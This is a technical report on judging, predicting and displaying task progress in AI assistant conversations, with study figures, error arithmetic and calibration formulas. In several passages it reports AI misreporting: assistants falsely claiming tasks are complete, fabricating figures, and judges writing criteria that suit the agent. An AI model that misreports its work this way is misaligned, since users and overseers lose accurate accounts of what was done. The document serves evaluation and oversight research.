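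These results support Bodhwani and colleagues' emphasis on evidence, but the judge also has to search for that evidence and know which specific criterion it is checking. Evidence can also be missing. When judges in *OSReward* (2026) saw only the last five screenshots of a computer task, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application itself, and it had fewer false positives than a judge that reads the record.

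A team that changes its judge model should also retest the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on five models. The simplest method was consistently best for Qwen and Gemini, while a method from an earlier benchmark was better for Claude and GLM.

### What carries over to live judging?

In both main studies, judges grade finished conversations, but a judge watching a live conversation probably also has trouble telling finished work from claimed work. When an assistant writes "I've updated your address" partway through, that message works like a closing message for the subtask, and the judge has to decide whether to believe it. Neither study tests this directly. The closest test is Advani's version without the closing message, in which Sonnet did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

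The failure rates among accepted work don't carry over to other settings, because they depend on how much of the work is finished. Suppose a judge passes 90% of finished subtasks and 20% of unfinished ones. If half of the subtasks it checks are finished, 18% of its "complete" verdicts are wrong. Early in a conversation, when perhaps only one in ten is finished, 67% are wrong. A team that measures its judge on finished conversations could therefore badly underestimate how often the progress bar will be wrong at the start, even without counting timing errors.

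A live judge has the advantage that the user is still present. If the telecom result reflects the customer's ability to check the work, false successes will be less of a problem when the user can see the result, such as a repaired phone or a paragraph on the screen. Refunds and booking changes are riskier because the user may have to rely on the assistant's claim until a problem appears later, such as a refund that doesn't arrive.

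## How well can progress be judged while the conversation is still going?

A judge that grades a finished conversation can use later turns to interpret earlier ones. If the assistant wrote "I'll send the form", the judge can read on to see whether it did. A live judge has to decide before that evidence exists. It also answers the same question after every turn, which gives it many chances to be wrong. It sometimes has to withdraw a verdict that was right at the time because the user has since changed the task.

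### Five errors of timing

The most obvious error is to mark a step as done when the assistant has only promised to do it. Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund the headphones," and the assistant replies, "Of course, I'll process that now." The refund hasn't been issued yet, and the tool call that should issue it may fail. The same error can occur when the assistant hands off a task. If it says, "I've asked the billing team to refund you," it has only requested the refund, and the completion condition should specify whether a request is enough.

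Handing off an unfinished step can make a model much more likely to report falsely that a task is complete. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) gave assistants scripted tasks and asked them to report which stage each task had reached. When the researchers removed a tool the assistant needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to completion. The assistants were reporting on their own work, so a separate judge might do better.

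The judge can also make the opposite error and mark a step late. For example, the assistant writes, "Your new SIM is active," and the customer replies, "Great, I have a signal. Can you also check my bill?" The SIM was active after the first message, but a cautious judge might wait for the customer's reply. The delay matters more if the program uses the verdict to tell the assistant what remains, because the assistant might activate the SIM again. Some delays are deliberate. Claude Code's /goal command, for instance, postpones its check until background work has ended.

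Wang and colleagues measured early and late errors in the telecom part of τ²-bench. Every message to the customer had to end with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The state is the same in the first two stages, so they accepted either tag until the state first changed.

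| Assistant | Correct before acting | Correct when partly done | Correct when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

Five models did worst in the middle of the task. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong tags there named a stage the task had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 did worst at the end, where every wrong tag named an earlier stage. They often didn't mark the task complete until the customer had written something suggesting the problem was solved, although the study can't establish that this was why they delayed. A team that upgrades its judge could see a similar shift between early and late errors, so it should measure the two separately.

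The two newest GPT models both put their tags inside an extra layer of JSON, a structured text format, and their figures in the table depend on ignoring that layer. With a strict parser, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero at every stage.

In the scripted tasks, the assistants often left out the report or made the next tool call instead. This supports using a second model, which has no other work to do when a report is due. In another test, the assistant had to print a marker when it finished, and its completion rate was 13 percentage points lower than when the program stopped once the tool calls ended. Of the runs with this rule, 22.7% ended because the marker was missing and 1.6% ended because the assistant claimed completion too early.

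A third error is keeping a step marked complete after the user changes or cancels it. A customer asks for the 9 o'clock train to Leeds, the assistant books it, and the judge marks the step complete. Two turns later the customer writes, "My meeting has moved, so I need the 2 o'clock instead." The judge should then treat the step as incomplete until the assistant has changed the ticket. If the customer instead writes, "The meeting is off, so forget Leeds," the assistant has to cancel the ticket and get a refund, which was never on the list of subtasks.

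Mehri and colleagues' tracker moves objectives towards complete. This suits simulated customers, whose written goals stay the same. But real users change their minds, so a judge of their conversations also needs a way to move a subtask back.

The judge can also miss steps that happen out of order. Suppose a broadband support script has three steps: restart the router, check the cables and run a speed test. The customer begins, "I've already changed the cables, and the speed test shows 3 megabits." A judge that tests only the first open step finds no restart and marks nothing. If it also reads only the newest exchange, it will miss the customer's earlier statement when it reaches the other two steps. Polaris 4 recovers such answers by rereading the transcript, but only after the call.

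Finally, one message can complete several steps. For example, a customer who writes "It's order 4471, the shoes are too small, and please refund my card" has given the order number, the reason for the return and the refund method. If the judge can return only one step per turn, it misses the other two. Nobody has a reason to mention them again, so a judge that reads only the latest exchange may never mark them complete. P7's single prompt in the RSA study is an extreme example of a message that covers several steps.

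### How repeated checks multiply errors

Rereading the whole conversation and checking every open subtask would catch many of these cases, but each added check is another chance for error. Suppose a judge wrongly marks an unfinished subtask complete in 2% of checks, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false mark in *n* checks is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 33% for 20 checks. Checking five open subtasks on each of 20 turns takes 100 checks, which raises the chance to 87%.

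One remedy is to require two positive verdicts in a row. This works very well if errors are independent, but hardly at all if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. The table compares independent errors with errors that have an 80% chance of recurring at the next check, with an overall error rate of 2% in both cases.

| Rule and type of error | One subtask, 20 checks | Five subtasks, 100 checks |
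|---|---|---|
| One positive verdict, independent errors | 33% | 87% |
| Two in a row, independent errors | 0.7% | 4% |
| One positive verdict, recurring errors | 9% | 39% |
| Two in a row, recurring errors | 7% | 31% |

When a judge repeats its errors, the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer conversations, so fewer conversations contain a false mark. But a second verdict removes few of those false marks. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but a judge that rereads the same text probably does repeat its verdict, as GPT-4.1-mini nearly always did in Im's study. A second verdict is more useful if something relevant has happened since the first, such as a new tool result. Waiting for a second verdict delays every correct mark by at least one check.

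The same arithmetic applies to withdrawals. If five subtasks are complete and the judge rechecks each one on each of ten more turns, it makes 50 checks. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly withdrawing a completion mark, and errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one correct mark is 64%. This is another reason to withdraw a mark only on clear evidence.

Real error rates can be at least this high. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models reread records of their own runs turn by turn. At each turn, the model either estimated how much of its budget it still needed or declared the task impossible. In runs that went on to succeed, the models wrongly declared the task impossible in 2.2% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 6.6% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of these checks.

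If errors at the 6.6% rate were independent, 20 checks would stop 74% of the runs that were going to succeed. In practice, stopping at the first "impossible" judgment lowered the five models' overall success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Part of the difference is because many runs were much shorter than 20 turns, but its size suggests that the false alarms also clustered in a few runs.

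### Can a system predict failure early?

A live system might also try to predict whether the whole task will succeed. This differs from deciding which steps are complete, because a conversation can be going well before any step is finished.

Researchers at AT&T studied this question in a series of papers long before language models. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011), which first appeared in 2002, used 4,692 calls answered by How May I Help You, AT&T's customer care system. About a third were "problematic", meaning that the caller hung up, a human agent took over or the system carried out the wrong task. A program learned if-then rules to predict problematic calls from features such as how confident the system was about which task the caller wanted and how long the caller's answer lasted.

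Always predicting success would have been right for 67.1% of calls. The best automatic versions were right for 70.1% after one exchange, 80.3% after two and 87.0% with the whole call. After two exchanges, one version with 79.2% accuracy caught 49.5% of the problematic calls, and 79.7% of its warnings were correct. That is useful for deciding when to bring in a person, but two exchanges were not always very early, since 97% of calls had five or fewer. The labels were also noisy because, as Walker and colleagues point out, a caller might hang up for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a crying child.

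Later work at Cambridge estimated success without knowing what the user wanted. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks on 18,000 simulated conversations about restaurants. The networks read features from each turn but judged success only after the conversation had ended, labelling more than 93% of test conversations correctly. The labels served as feedback for training the dialogue system. A companion paper, *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015), spread the overall rating over individual turns so that the system would learn faster.

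In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016), the next version of the estimator asked the user whether the conversation had succeeded only when it was unsure, which happened in 454 of 2,550 conversations. In the other 2,096, it reported no failures that users had rated as successes, but it found only 52% of the 204 failures. It was confident that nearly half of the failures were successes, and asking only when unsure can't prevent that kind of error. A progress judge could use the same approach during a conversation, with the same limitation.

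Recent predictors for AI agents have more impressive reported results. *EarlyEval* (2026) rescores a run after every step, using one set of decision trees trained to recognise success and another to recognise failure. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the model's internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that predictors of agent failure may mostly recognise hard tasks. They give the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90. But it uses no information from the attempts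 themselves, so it can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task, and its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

Most published scores pool all the tasks. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, less than 0.07% of the comparisons used to compute a pooled AUROC were between two attempts at the same task by the same model. When they counted only those comparisons, early predictors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. EarlyEval scored 0.72 on pooled tasks before the agent had done anything, but exactly 0.50 within tasks. Probes of internal activations averaged about 0.51 within tasks. These probes were new and were tested on programming tasks rather than by repeating the experiments of Ruan and colleagues, so the results cast doubt on the earlier finding but don't refute it.

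Prediction improved as runs went on, but mainly for weaker agents. For three Llama 3 models, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed close to chance (0.50). In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping unpromising runs increased the number of tasks solved only when the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. These figures come mostly from programming, and customer conversations may give a predictor more evidence, such as a customer's visible annoyance.

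A predictor can also wait to stop a run until the estimated chance of success is above 90% or below 10%, as *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes. On τ²-bench, this predictor stopped 45% of runs early, correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of those, and saved 20% of the steps. But in the τ²-bench conversations that Advani collected, always predicting success would have been right about 82% of the time. The runs in the two studies differ, so the 84% is hard to interpret without the success rate of the runs that the predictor stopped.

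An agent's stated confidence partway through a task is also a weak signal of whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models reported their confidence at every step while working on difficult research questions. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures tested, including confidence, averaged above 0.60.

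They suggest this happens because agents change direction. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador began with 70% confidence, which fell to 55% as it tried other searches. It then found the right person and finished at 95%. The early figures were for searches it later abandoned. Agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs on one benchmark. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again.

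The models in BAGEN were also late to predict failure. In failed runs, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run the first time the model rated the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. This prediction may be easier than most, because exceeding the budget counted as failure and the model was given a running total of its usage.

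### How much work is left?

The simplest way to estimate the percentage for a progress bar is to count subtasks. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, gives a finished subtask full credit and a running one half credit. With two of five subtasks finished and one running, progress is (2 + 0.5) / 5, or 50%. If reaching that point took ten minutes, EffGen predicts another ten. It gives no time estimate below 10% progress, because the prediction would be unreliable.

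Counting completed subtasks can misjudge progress because subtasks often take different amounts of work. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a system that schedules agents' work to reduce carbon emissions, uses a small second model to split each task into phases and estimate how long each phase will take. While the agent works, the second model compares the plan with the phases completed, tool calls made and tokens generated, then revises its estimate of the time remaining.

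A model can also estimate the percentage directly, but the estimate is hard to check because few tasks have a true completion percentage to compare it with. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), an agent estimates its progress while shopping online and revises the estimates once it knows the outcome. In the paper's example, searching for a mouse gets 10%, opening a product page 35%, adding it to the basket 70% and buying it 90%. Under the instructions for the revision, values should start near zero, generally not fall, and end near 100 if the purchase succeeded, which partly explains why the revised numbers look orderly.

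In *Models watching models* (Olickel, 2026), the software company Southbridge compares two ways of asking a second model about progress, using recorded runs from its own software. The second model, Jev, is a fast, cheap classifier. When asked to rate completion from 1 to 100, it once returned 100, 100 and 1 for three identical requests. Its results were steadier when it chose between written descriptions of how far the work had got. On the same three calls, that method gave 71.6, 70.6 and 68.8.

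Southbridge asked for a numerical progress estimate three times at each of 195 places in 13 runs, and all three answers matched at 149 of them. But in one run with 333 recorded events, the estimate jumped by at least 20 points 78 times, compared with twice for the written levels. Smoothing the estimates removed 72% of the movement but made predictions of the remaining cost worse, so a steadier progress bar can be less accurate.

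Across 500 runs, adding Jev's readings to ordinary counters reduced the error in predicting time by about 18% and in predicting spending by about 19%, measured on runs not used for fitting. The readings cost $2.30 in total. The gains are worth that price, but Olickel doesn't give the size of the original error in minutes or dollars. The runs were also repetitive, with 415 of the 441 in the published chart coming from writing briefs, reviewing pages or verification. Conversations in which users keep changing their requests would probably be harder to predict.

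Estimates of remaining work also tend to be too low. All five models in BAGEN underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it, in all four test environments. The models gave their estimates as ranges, but even in the best result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro on a simulated warehouse, the range contained the true value only 50.2% of the time. For the warehouse's spending, extending the average rate so far was often about as accurate as asking the model.

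## How can the verdicts be made more reliable?

A judge makes some errors because it lacks evidence and others because it misreads the evidence it has. A larger model mainly helps with misreading, so it makes sense to improve the evidence and the instructions before paying for one.

### Checks that run before the judge

Ordinary code can settle some cases without a model. In the *ToolTurns* benchmark, assistants call simulated web services, which sometimes return a description of the service instead of data. If every substantive tool result for a subtask is such a description, code marks the subtask as failed without running the judge.

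The gate adds almost no overhead, but it decided only 20 of 70,740 subtasks, and removing it would change any assistant's success rate by at most 0.03 percentage points. The benchmark includes no separate accuracy figure for those 20 decisions.

A progress judge could benefit more from gates written for particular subtasks. If the condition is "the shop has issued the refund" and the log contains no successful refund call, code can return "not yet met" without running the judge. If the assistant first calls the refund tool on turn 15, the gate replaces the judge's checks on the first 14 turns. With an independent 2% chance of error on each check, the judge would have had a 25% chance of making at least one false mark over those turns.

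### Judging one subtask at a time

Each conversation in *ToolTurns* contains three requests, and the judge sees only the part that belongs to one of them. The judge agreed with people at κ = 0.68, where κ is agreement corrected for chance, as in the PARADISE formula. The paper doesn't give the sample size for this figure or compare the judge with one that reads the whole conversation, so we don't know whether showing the judge only one part helped.

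A judge that sees only an extract of the conversation can make errors. In one conversation, a tool reported that a user's wallet held 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC, two cryptocurrencies. When the user then asked for a breakdown, a second tool returned an empty list, and the assistant repeated the earlier figures. The judge labeled the figures fabricated because the first tool's result was outside the extract. Including earlier tool results would have used more tokens, but the judge could have seen where the figures came from. It may still have been right to fail the answer, since the assistant never explained why the two tools disagreed.

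The judge's explanations mention fabricated or unsupported content in 16.5% of failed follow-up requests, compared with 7.3% of failed first requests. Missing evidence could explain part of the difference, but assistants may also fabricate more as a conversation goes on.

Another error came from missed boundaries between requests. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote its answer as plain text instead of calling the tool that closes a request. In one case, the request stayed open while the user kept chatting, and the judge compared an answer about food with a question about when a basketball game started.

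Giving the judge more evidence won't help if the evidence is wrong. When a tool converted a meeting time to Pacific time without allowing for daylight saving, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct time instead. The judge failed the answer for contradicting the tool.

### Requiring a tool call

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule about evidence. Its judge, GPT-4.1, receives a written subgoal such as "Agent should enable Wifi", along with the conversation and the tool log. If the log contains no relevant tool call, the judge must mark the subgoal incomplete, however convincing the assistant's reply or reasoning is. The judge runs several times on each subgoal, and the majority verdict is used.

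The judge's agreement with people ranged from κ = 0.60 to 0.94 across eight small samples totaling 274 subgoals. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted cases that people found ambiguous as agreement. On both benchmarks, agreement was lowest when GPT-4.1 judged an assistant that also ran on GPT-4.1. Self-preference could explain this, but so could chance, since those samples had only 37 and 40 subgoals. Chong and colleagues didn't test the judge without the rule, so the rule's own effect is unknown.

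The rule should catch an assistant that claims to have made a booking it never attempted. It helps much less when the assistant made a relevant call that didn't have the intended effect. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't tell whether a database changed if the log doesn't show it. The rule would also help little with the shop assistant in GAUGE, which made 12 of 13 calls correctly, unless each order had its own subgoal.

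The rule is too strict for some subtasks. GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3% of the first requests in *ToolTurns* without calling any of the web services, and the judge passed 44.3% of those. A blanket rule would have failed them all. Attaching the requirement to individual subtasks is better, because "cancel the booking" needs a tool call but "explain how cancellation works" may not.

### Changing how the judge is asked

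*OSWorld-Pro* went through three main prompt designs for judging agents that operate a computer. An average run has 55 steps and 9 subgoals.

| Design | Calls for an average run | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every subgoal at every step | about 500, plus follow-up questions | All the first questions can run at once |
| Ask once per step, listing the subgoals that earlier steps worked on | 55, plus follow-up questions | Each step must wait for the one before |
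| Ask about the whole run at once | 1 | One long request |

The second design lets the judge use the order of the subgoals, but waiting for each answer makes it slow. The third avoids the wait by putting up to hundreds of screenshots in one request, which only GPT-5.6 models accepted. A text conversation is much smaller, so this limit would rarely matter for a progress judge.

*OSWorld-Pro* reports accuracy only for the third design, so the designs are compared here only on calls and delay. In its best configuration, the judge gave the same final status as the human annotators for 94.1% of subgoals, while a second person matched them on 95.6%. A judge that always answered "complete" would have scored about 65%, because that share of the subgoals was complete.

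For a live judge, the nearest equivalent is one call per turn that covers every open subtask.

The same judge was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. On feasibility, *OSWorld-Pro* reports a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers) of 61.9 for the judge and 91.6 for people. More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to call a subgoal infeasible. It did so in 9.7% of its labels without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, compared with 15.3% for people. A team that lets its judge end a session as "impossible" should therefore test that verdict separately.

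*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that instructions matter. Its judge writes the criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. When a single call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, the model tended to write criteria that suited the agent's behaviour. It also tended to add requirements that the user had never stated. The judge now scores the run twice, with and without the relevant screenshots, and a difference between the two scores can expose a claim that the screenshots don't support.

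This judge wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while two older judges wrongly passed at least 22% and 45%. Its agreement with people rose from almost zero to about κ = 0.7 over 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to better criteria, though they call that estimate anecdotal. An automated research agent reached about 70% of the expert's result in a day, and when it started from the expert's best version, it improved on it. Both the expert and the agent needed human labels to test each version.

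### Calibrating a judge on labelled conversations

To calibrate a progress judge, a team can sample moments at which the judge would run and cut each transcript at that turn. It then finds out which subtasks were complete at that moment, from the environment state if possible and otherwise from human labels. Running the judge on the shortened transcripts gives two figures:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of complete subtasks that the judge marks complete.
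- *Specificity* is the share of incomplete subtasks that the judge marks incomplete.

Suppose sensitivity is 95%, specificity is 90%, and a subtask is complete at 20% of checks. In 1,000 checks, the results would be:

| True status | Judge marks complete | Judge marks incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (200) | 190 | 10 |
| Incomplete (800) | 80 | 720 |

The judge marks subtasks complete 270 times and is right 190 times, or about 70%. Catching every completed subtask (perfect sensitivity) would raise that only to 71%, because most of the wrong marks come from the 800 incomplete cases. Correctly rejecting 98% of those cases (98% specificity) would raise it to 92%. When most checks fall on unfinished work, a stricter condition for "complete" improves reliability more than catching every completion does.

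The team should make these measurements on different conversations from the ones it used to improve the prompt. Otherwise it may only measure how well the prompt fits those conversations.

### Correcting a completion rate

A team may also want to know how often users finish a subtask. The judge's raw count is biased, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct it with a formula from 1978. If θ is the true completion rate, the judge will report

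p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts correct marks and the second counts false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity reports that 80% of subtasks are complete, the estimated true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. The correction is small here because the false completions and missed completions nearly cancel out. If the same judge reported 50%, the estimate would be only 31%, since the judge would mark 30% of subtasks complete even if the assistant had completed none.

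The formula corrects a total but can't identify which marks are wrong. It is useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, but it won't fix one user's progress bar.

The estimate also has a margin of error, which depends on the number of labels as well as the number of conversations. Suppose the 80% comes from 1,000 subtasks, and the team measured sensitivity and specificity on 100 complete and 100 incomplete examples. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 85%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. In a different example, they find that an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

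They recommend labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten complete and ten incomplete examples, and then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. When the completion rate is near 77%, the complete examples contribute most. The calibration set can have a different mix of complete and incomplete cases from real use, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both settings.

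*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration for another assistant assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. This assumption is doubtful because Li found that the same judge's false acceptance rate varied widely between coding agents. A team should probably recalibrate whenever it changes the assistant.

The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1. In Im's study, GPT-4.1-mini passed about 98% of correct conversations and 92% of failed ones. The denominator is then about 0.06, so a one-point error in the reported rate moves the estimate by roughly 17 points, and no practical amount of labelling makes such a judge useful.

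Checks from the same conversation are not independent either, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in scientific peer review, using GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers' comments made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches. The study calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, keeping each paper's comments together. A team calibrating a progress judge should resample whole conversations in the same way.

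### When is a larger judge worth paying for?

*OSWorld-Pro*, from September 2026, compares prices for three sizes of GPT-5.6 at different levels of reasoning. The accuracy column shows how often the judge got a subgoal's final status right.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Tokens written per run | Price per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (small) | none | 84.3% | 1,932 | $0.03 |
| Luna | maximum | 91.2% | 18,111 | $0.05 |
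| Terra (medium) | none | 91.5% | 1,961 | $0.31 |
| Terra | maximum | 93.9% | 18,266 | $0.51 |
| Sol (large) | none | 83.8% | 2,069 | $0.62 |
| Sol | maximum | 94.1% | 12,004 | $0.82 |

With maximum reasoning, the largest model costs 16 times as much as the smallest and gets about three more subgoals right in every 100. Its advantage over the medium model is negligible. But maximum reasoning delays the small model's verdicts, because the model writes more than nine times as many tokens as it does without reasoning. *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't give delays in seconds. Advani's judges took about four seconds per conversation, which is acceptable for a progress bar but awkward if the assistant has to wait for each verdict. For a judge that must answer quickly, the medium model without reasoning looks best in this table.

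A live judge costs more than one that runs once, because it rereads the conversation every turn. The totals in *OSWorld-Pro* imply prices of about $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Sol, and $0.20 and $1.20 for Luna. Suppose a text conversation grows by 500 tokens a turn for 20 turns, and each turn the judge reads the conversation so far plus 1,000 tokens of instructions, then writes 200 tokens. Judging the whole conversation would cost about $0.58 with Sol and $0.03 with Luna. Judging five subtasks in separate calls would raise those figures to $2.90 and $0.15. Caching the repeated part of the prompt should lower them. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, which searches for evidence, cost about $3 per run.

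It is cheaper to run the small judge every turn and call the large one only to confirm a "complete" verdict. With seven calls to the large judge, the example conversation would cost about $0.23. The large judge can reject incorrect "complete" verdicts, but it can't find completed subtasks that the small judge missed.

Before switching to a larger judge model, a team can rerun the small one on a sample of its errors, with the missing evidence added. If it now gets most of them right, it needed better input. If it still fails, a larger model is more likely to help.

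### Does a panel of judges help?

Several judges are worth less than their number suggests, because they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

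where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

On three datasets, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed on a puzzle in the first dataset, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The datasets contained short language puzzles on which people often disagree, so the figures may differ for task completion. Still, a team with labelled conversations should first use them to find its best single judge.

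Choosing a judge from another model family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. If two candidate judges are about equally accurate, it is sensible to choose the one from a different family, particularly when the other is the assistant's own model.

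Two judges can still be useful if the program marks a subtask complete only when both say it is. If each judge has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and subtasks are complete at 20% of checks, about 70% of one judge's "complete" verdicts are right. Requiring agreement raises this to about 96% if the judges' errors are independent, but only to about 84% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39 among both complete and incomplete subtasks. In the correlated case, the pair misses about 8% of completions, compared with 5% for one judge. The second judge also doubles the price. Repeated verdicts from one judge have a similar weakness because their errors are also correlated.

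### When should the system ask the user?

Asking the user takes almost no computing but interrupts them, so it is best kept for verdicts with consequences, such as those that end the session or remove an objective from the assistant's instructions.

The question is useful only if the user can see the result, so it suits a repaired phone better than a refund.

Kohli's results suggest that asking only when two judges disagree will miss many errors, because the judges are often wrong together. Asking only when one judge is unsure also misses errors, as Su and colleagues found with their restaurant system. For a costly or irreversible step, it is safer to ask every time.

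### When there is no environment state

Tutoring, writing and coaching usually have no database to show that a subtask is complete, so some of the remedies above don't work there. For example, the rule used by Chong and colleagues would mark every step of an ordinary tutoring conversation incomplete, because the tutor calls no tools. They leave open-ended conversation to future work.

Human labels can replace the environment state in calibration. Lee and colleagues define the truth as what people judge it to be, so both worked examples apply unchanged. But they assume that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements, so two people should label the same conversations independently before anyone tests a judge. If they often disagree about whether a student "understands the method", the team needs a clearer completion condition, which a better model won't provide.

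Changing the conversation so that it produces evidence often helps. In the RSA exercise, the tutor could give the student two new primes, 5 and 7, and ask for the totient without further help. Code can check that the answer is 24. A correct answer shows that the student can do the calculation, which "OK, I get it" does not, although it doesn't show that the student will remember the method next week.

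Writing subtasks usually need a mixture of checks. Code can count words and confirm that a required section exists. A judge model can look for each point the user asked to include and quote the passage where it appears. For tone, the system should ask the user to approve a particular draft, and withdraw the completion mark if that draft changes.

The result of coaching often comes after the conversation. A judge can check that a user preparing to ask for a raise has chosen a figure and rehearsed an opening sentence, but not that they later spoke to their manager. If the user returns and says they did, their word is the only evidence, so the system can record the step as "reported by the user".

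## How is progress shown to users?

Users can see a verdict as a mark on a progress bar, a coloured symbol or a line of text. In some systems, only the company that runs the assistant sees it.

| System | What appears | Reason for the verdict | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation Progress Guide | A marker for each completed step | Not shown | Stop or continue at the end |
| OnGoal | A coloured symbol for each goal, under each reply | One click away, with quoted evidence | The goals, but not the verdicts |
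| Claude Code's /goal | A verdict each turn, plus time, turns and tokens | One keystroke away | Clear or replace the goal |
| Twilio's Task Completion | One label per finished conversation, for the company | Beside the label | Nothing |

### Four displays

At the start of the RSA exercise, the Conversation Progress Guide's bar is empty except for an inactive marker at the far end, which stands for the final goal. A student who completes the first and third steps sees two markers side by side, and the marker for the second step later appears between them. Jeong and colleagues fixed the markers' order to teach the procedure. They left unfinished steps off the bar so that students would notice their successes, following the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory that success is the strongest source of confidence in one's abilities. If the student chooses to continue when the completion window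 appears, the judge keeps tracking progress, and the window can appear again.

OnGoal puts symbols under the user's message to show which goals the judge found in it. Symbols under the reply are green if the reply confirms a goal, red if it contradicts the goal and yellow if it ignores it. Clicking one opens the judge's explanation and highlights the supporting phrases in the same colour. A side panel has tabs for a list of goals with their past verdicts, a timeline of how goals merged and changed, and a written log of events. Selecting a goal filters the chat to the replies that the judge checked against it, and the user can highlight sentences that recur or stand out. In the study by Coscia and colleagues, people found the explanations most useful for evaluating a reply, and the timeline and log least useful overall. But they had only a few fixed goals, so there was little to show on a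 timeline.

The /goal display is for users who may not be watching. While a goal is active, an indicator shows how long it has been running. Each verdict appears in the transcript, and pressing Ctrl+O shows the reason for it. According to Anthropic, typing /goal on its own opens a status view with the condition, running time, number of turns evaluated, tokens used and the judge's latest reason.

Twilio sells software that companies use to run phone and messaging services. Its Task Completion check returns a label and a one-sentence reason when a conversation ends, so it doesn't show progress during the conversation. The four labels are RESOLVED, UNRESOLVED, ESCALATED (the conversation went to a human) and AGENT_DECLINED (the assistant refused because of a policy or a limit on its role). The Agile Brand Guide's *Twilio Adds Hallucination Detection and Task Completion Scoring for AI Agents*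 (2026) dates the check's public beta to November 17, 2026. A company that uses the check can study results across all its conversations, and Twilio's *Product changelog and announcements* (2026) describes a new record that the company can copy into its own reporting tools.

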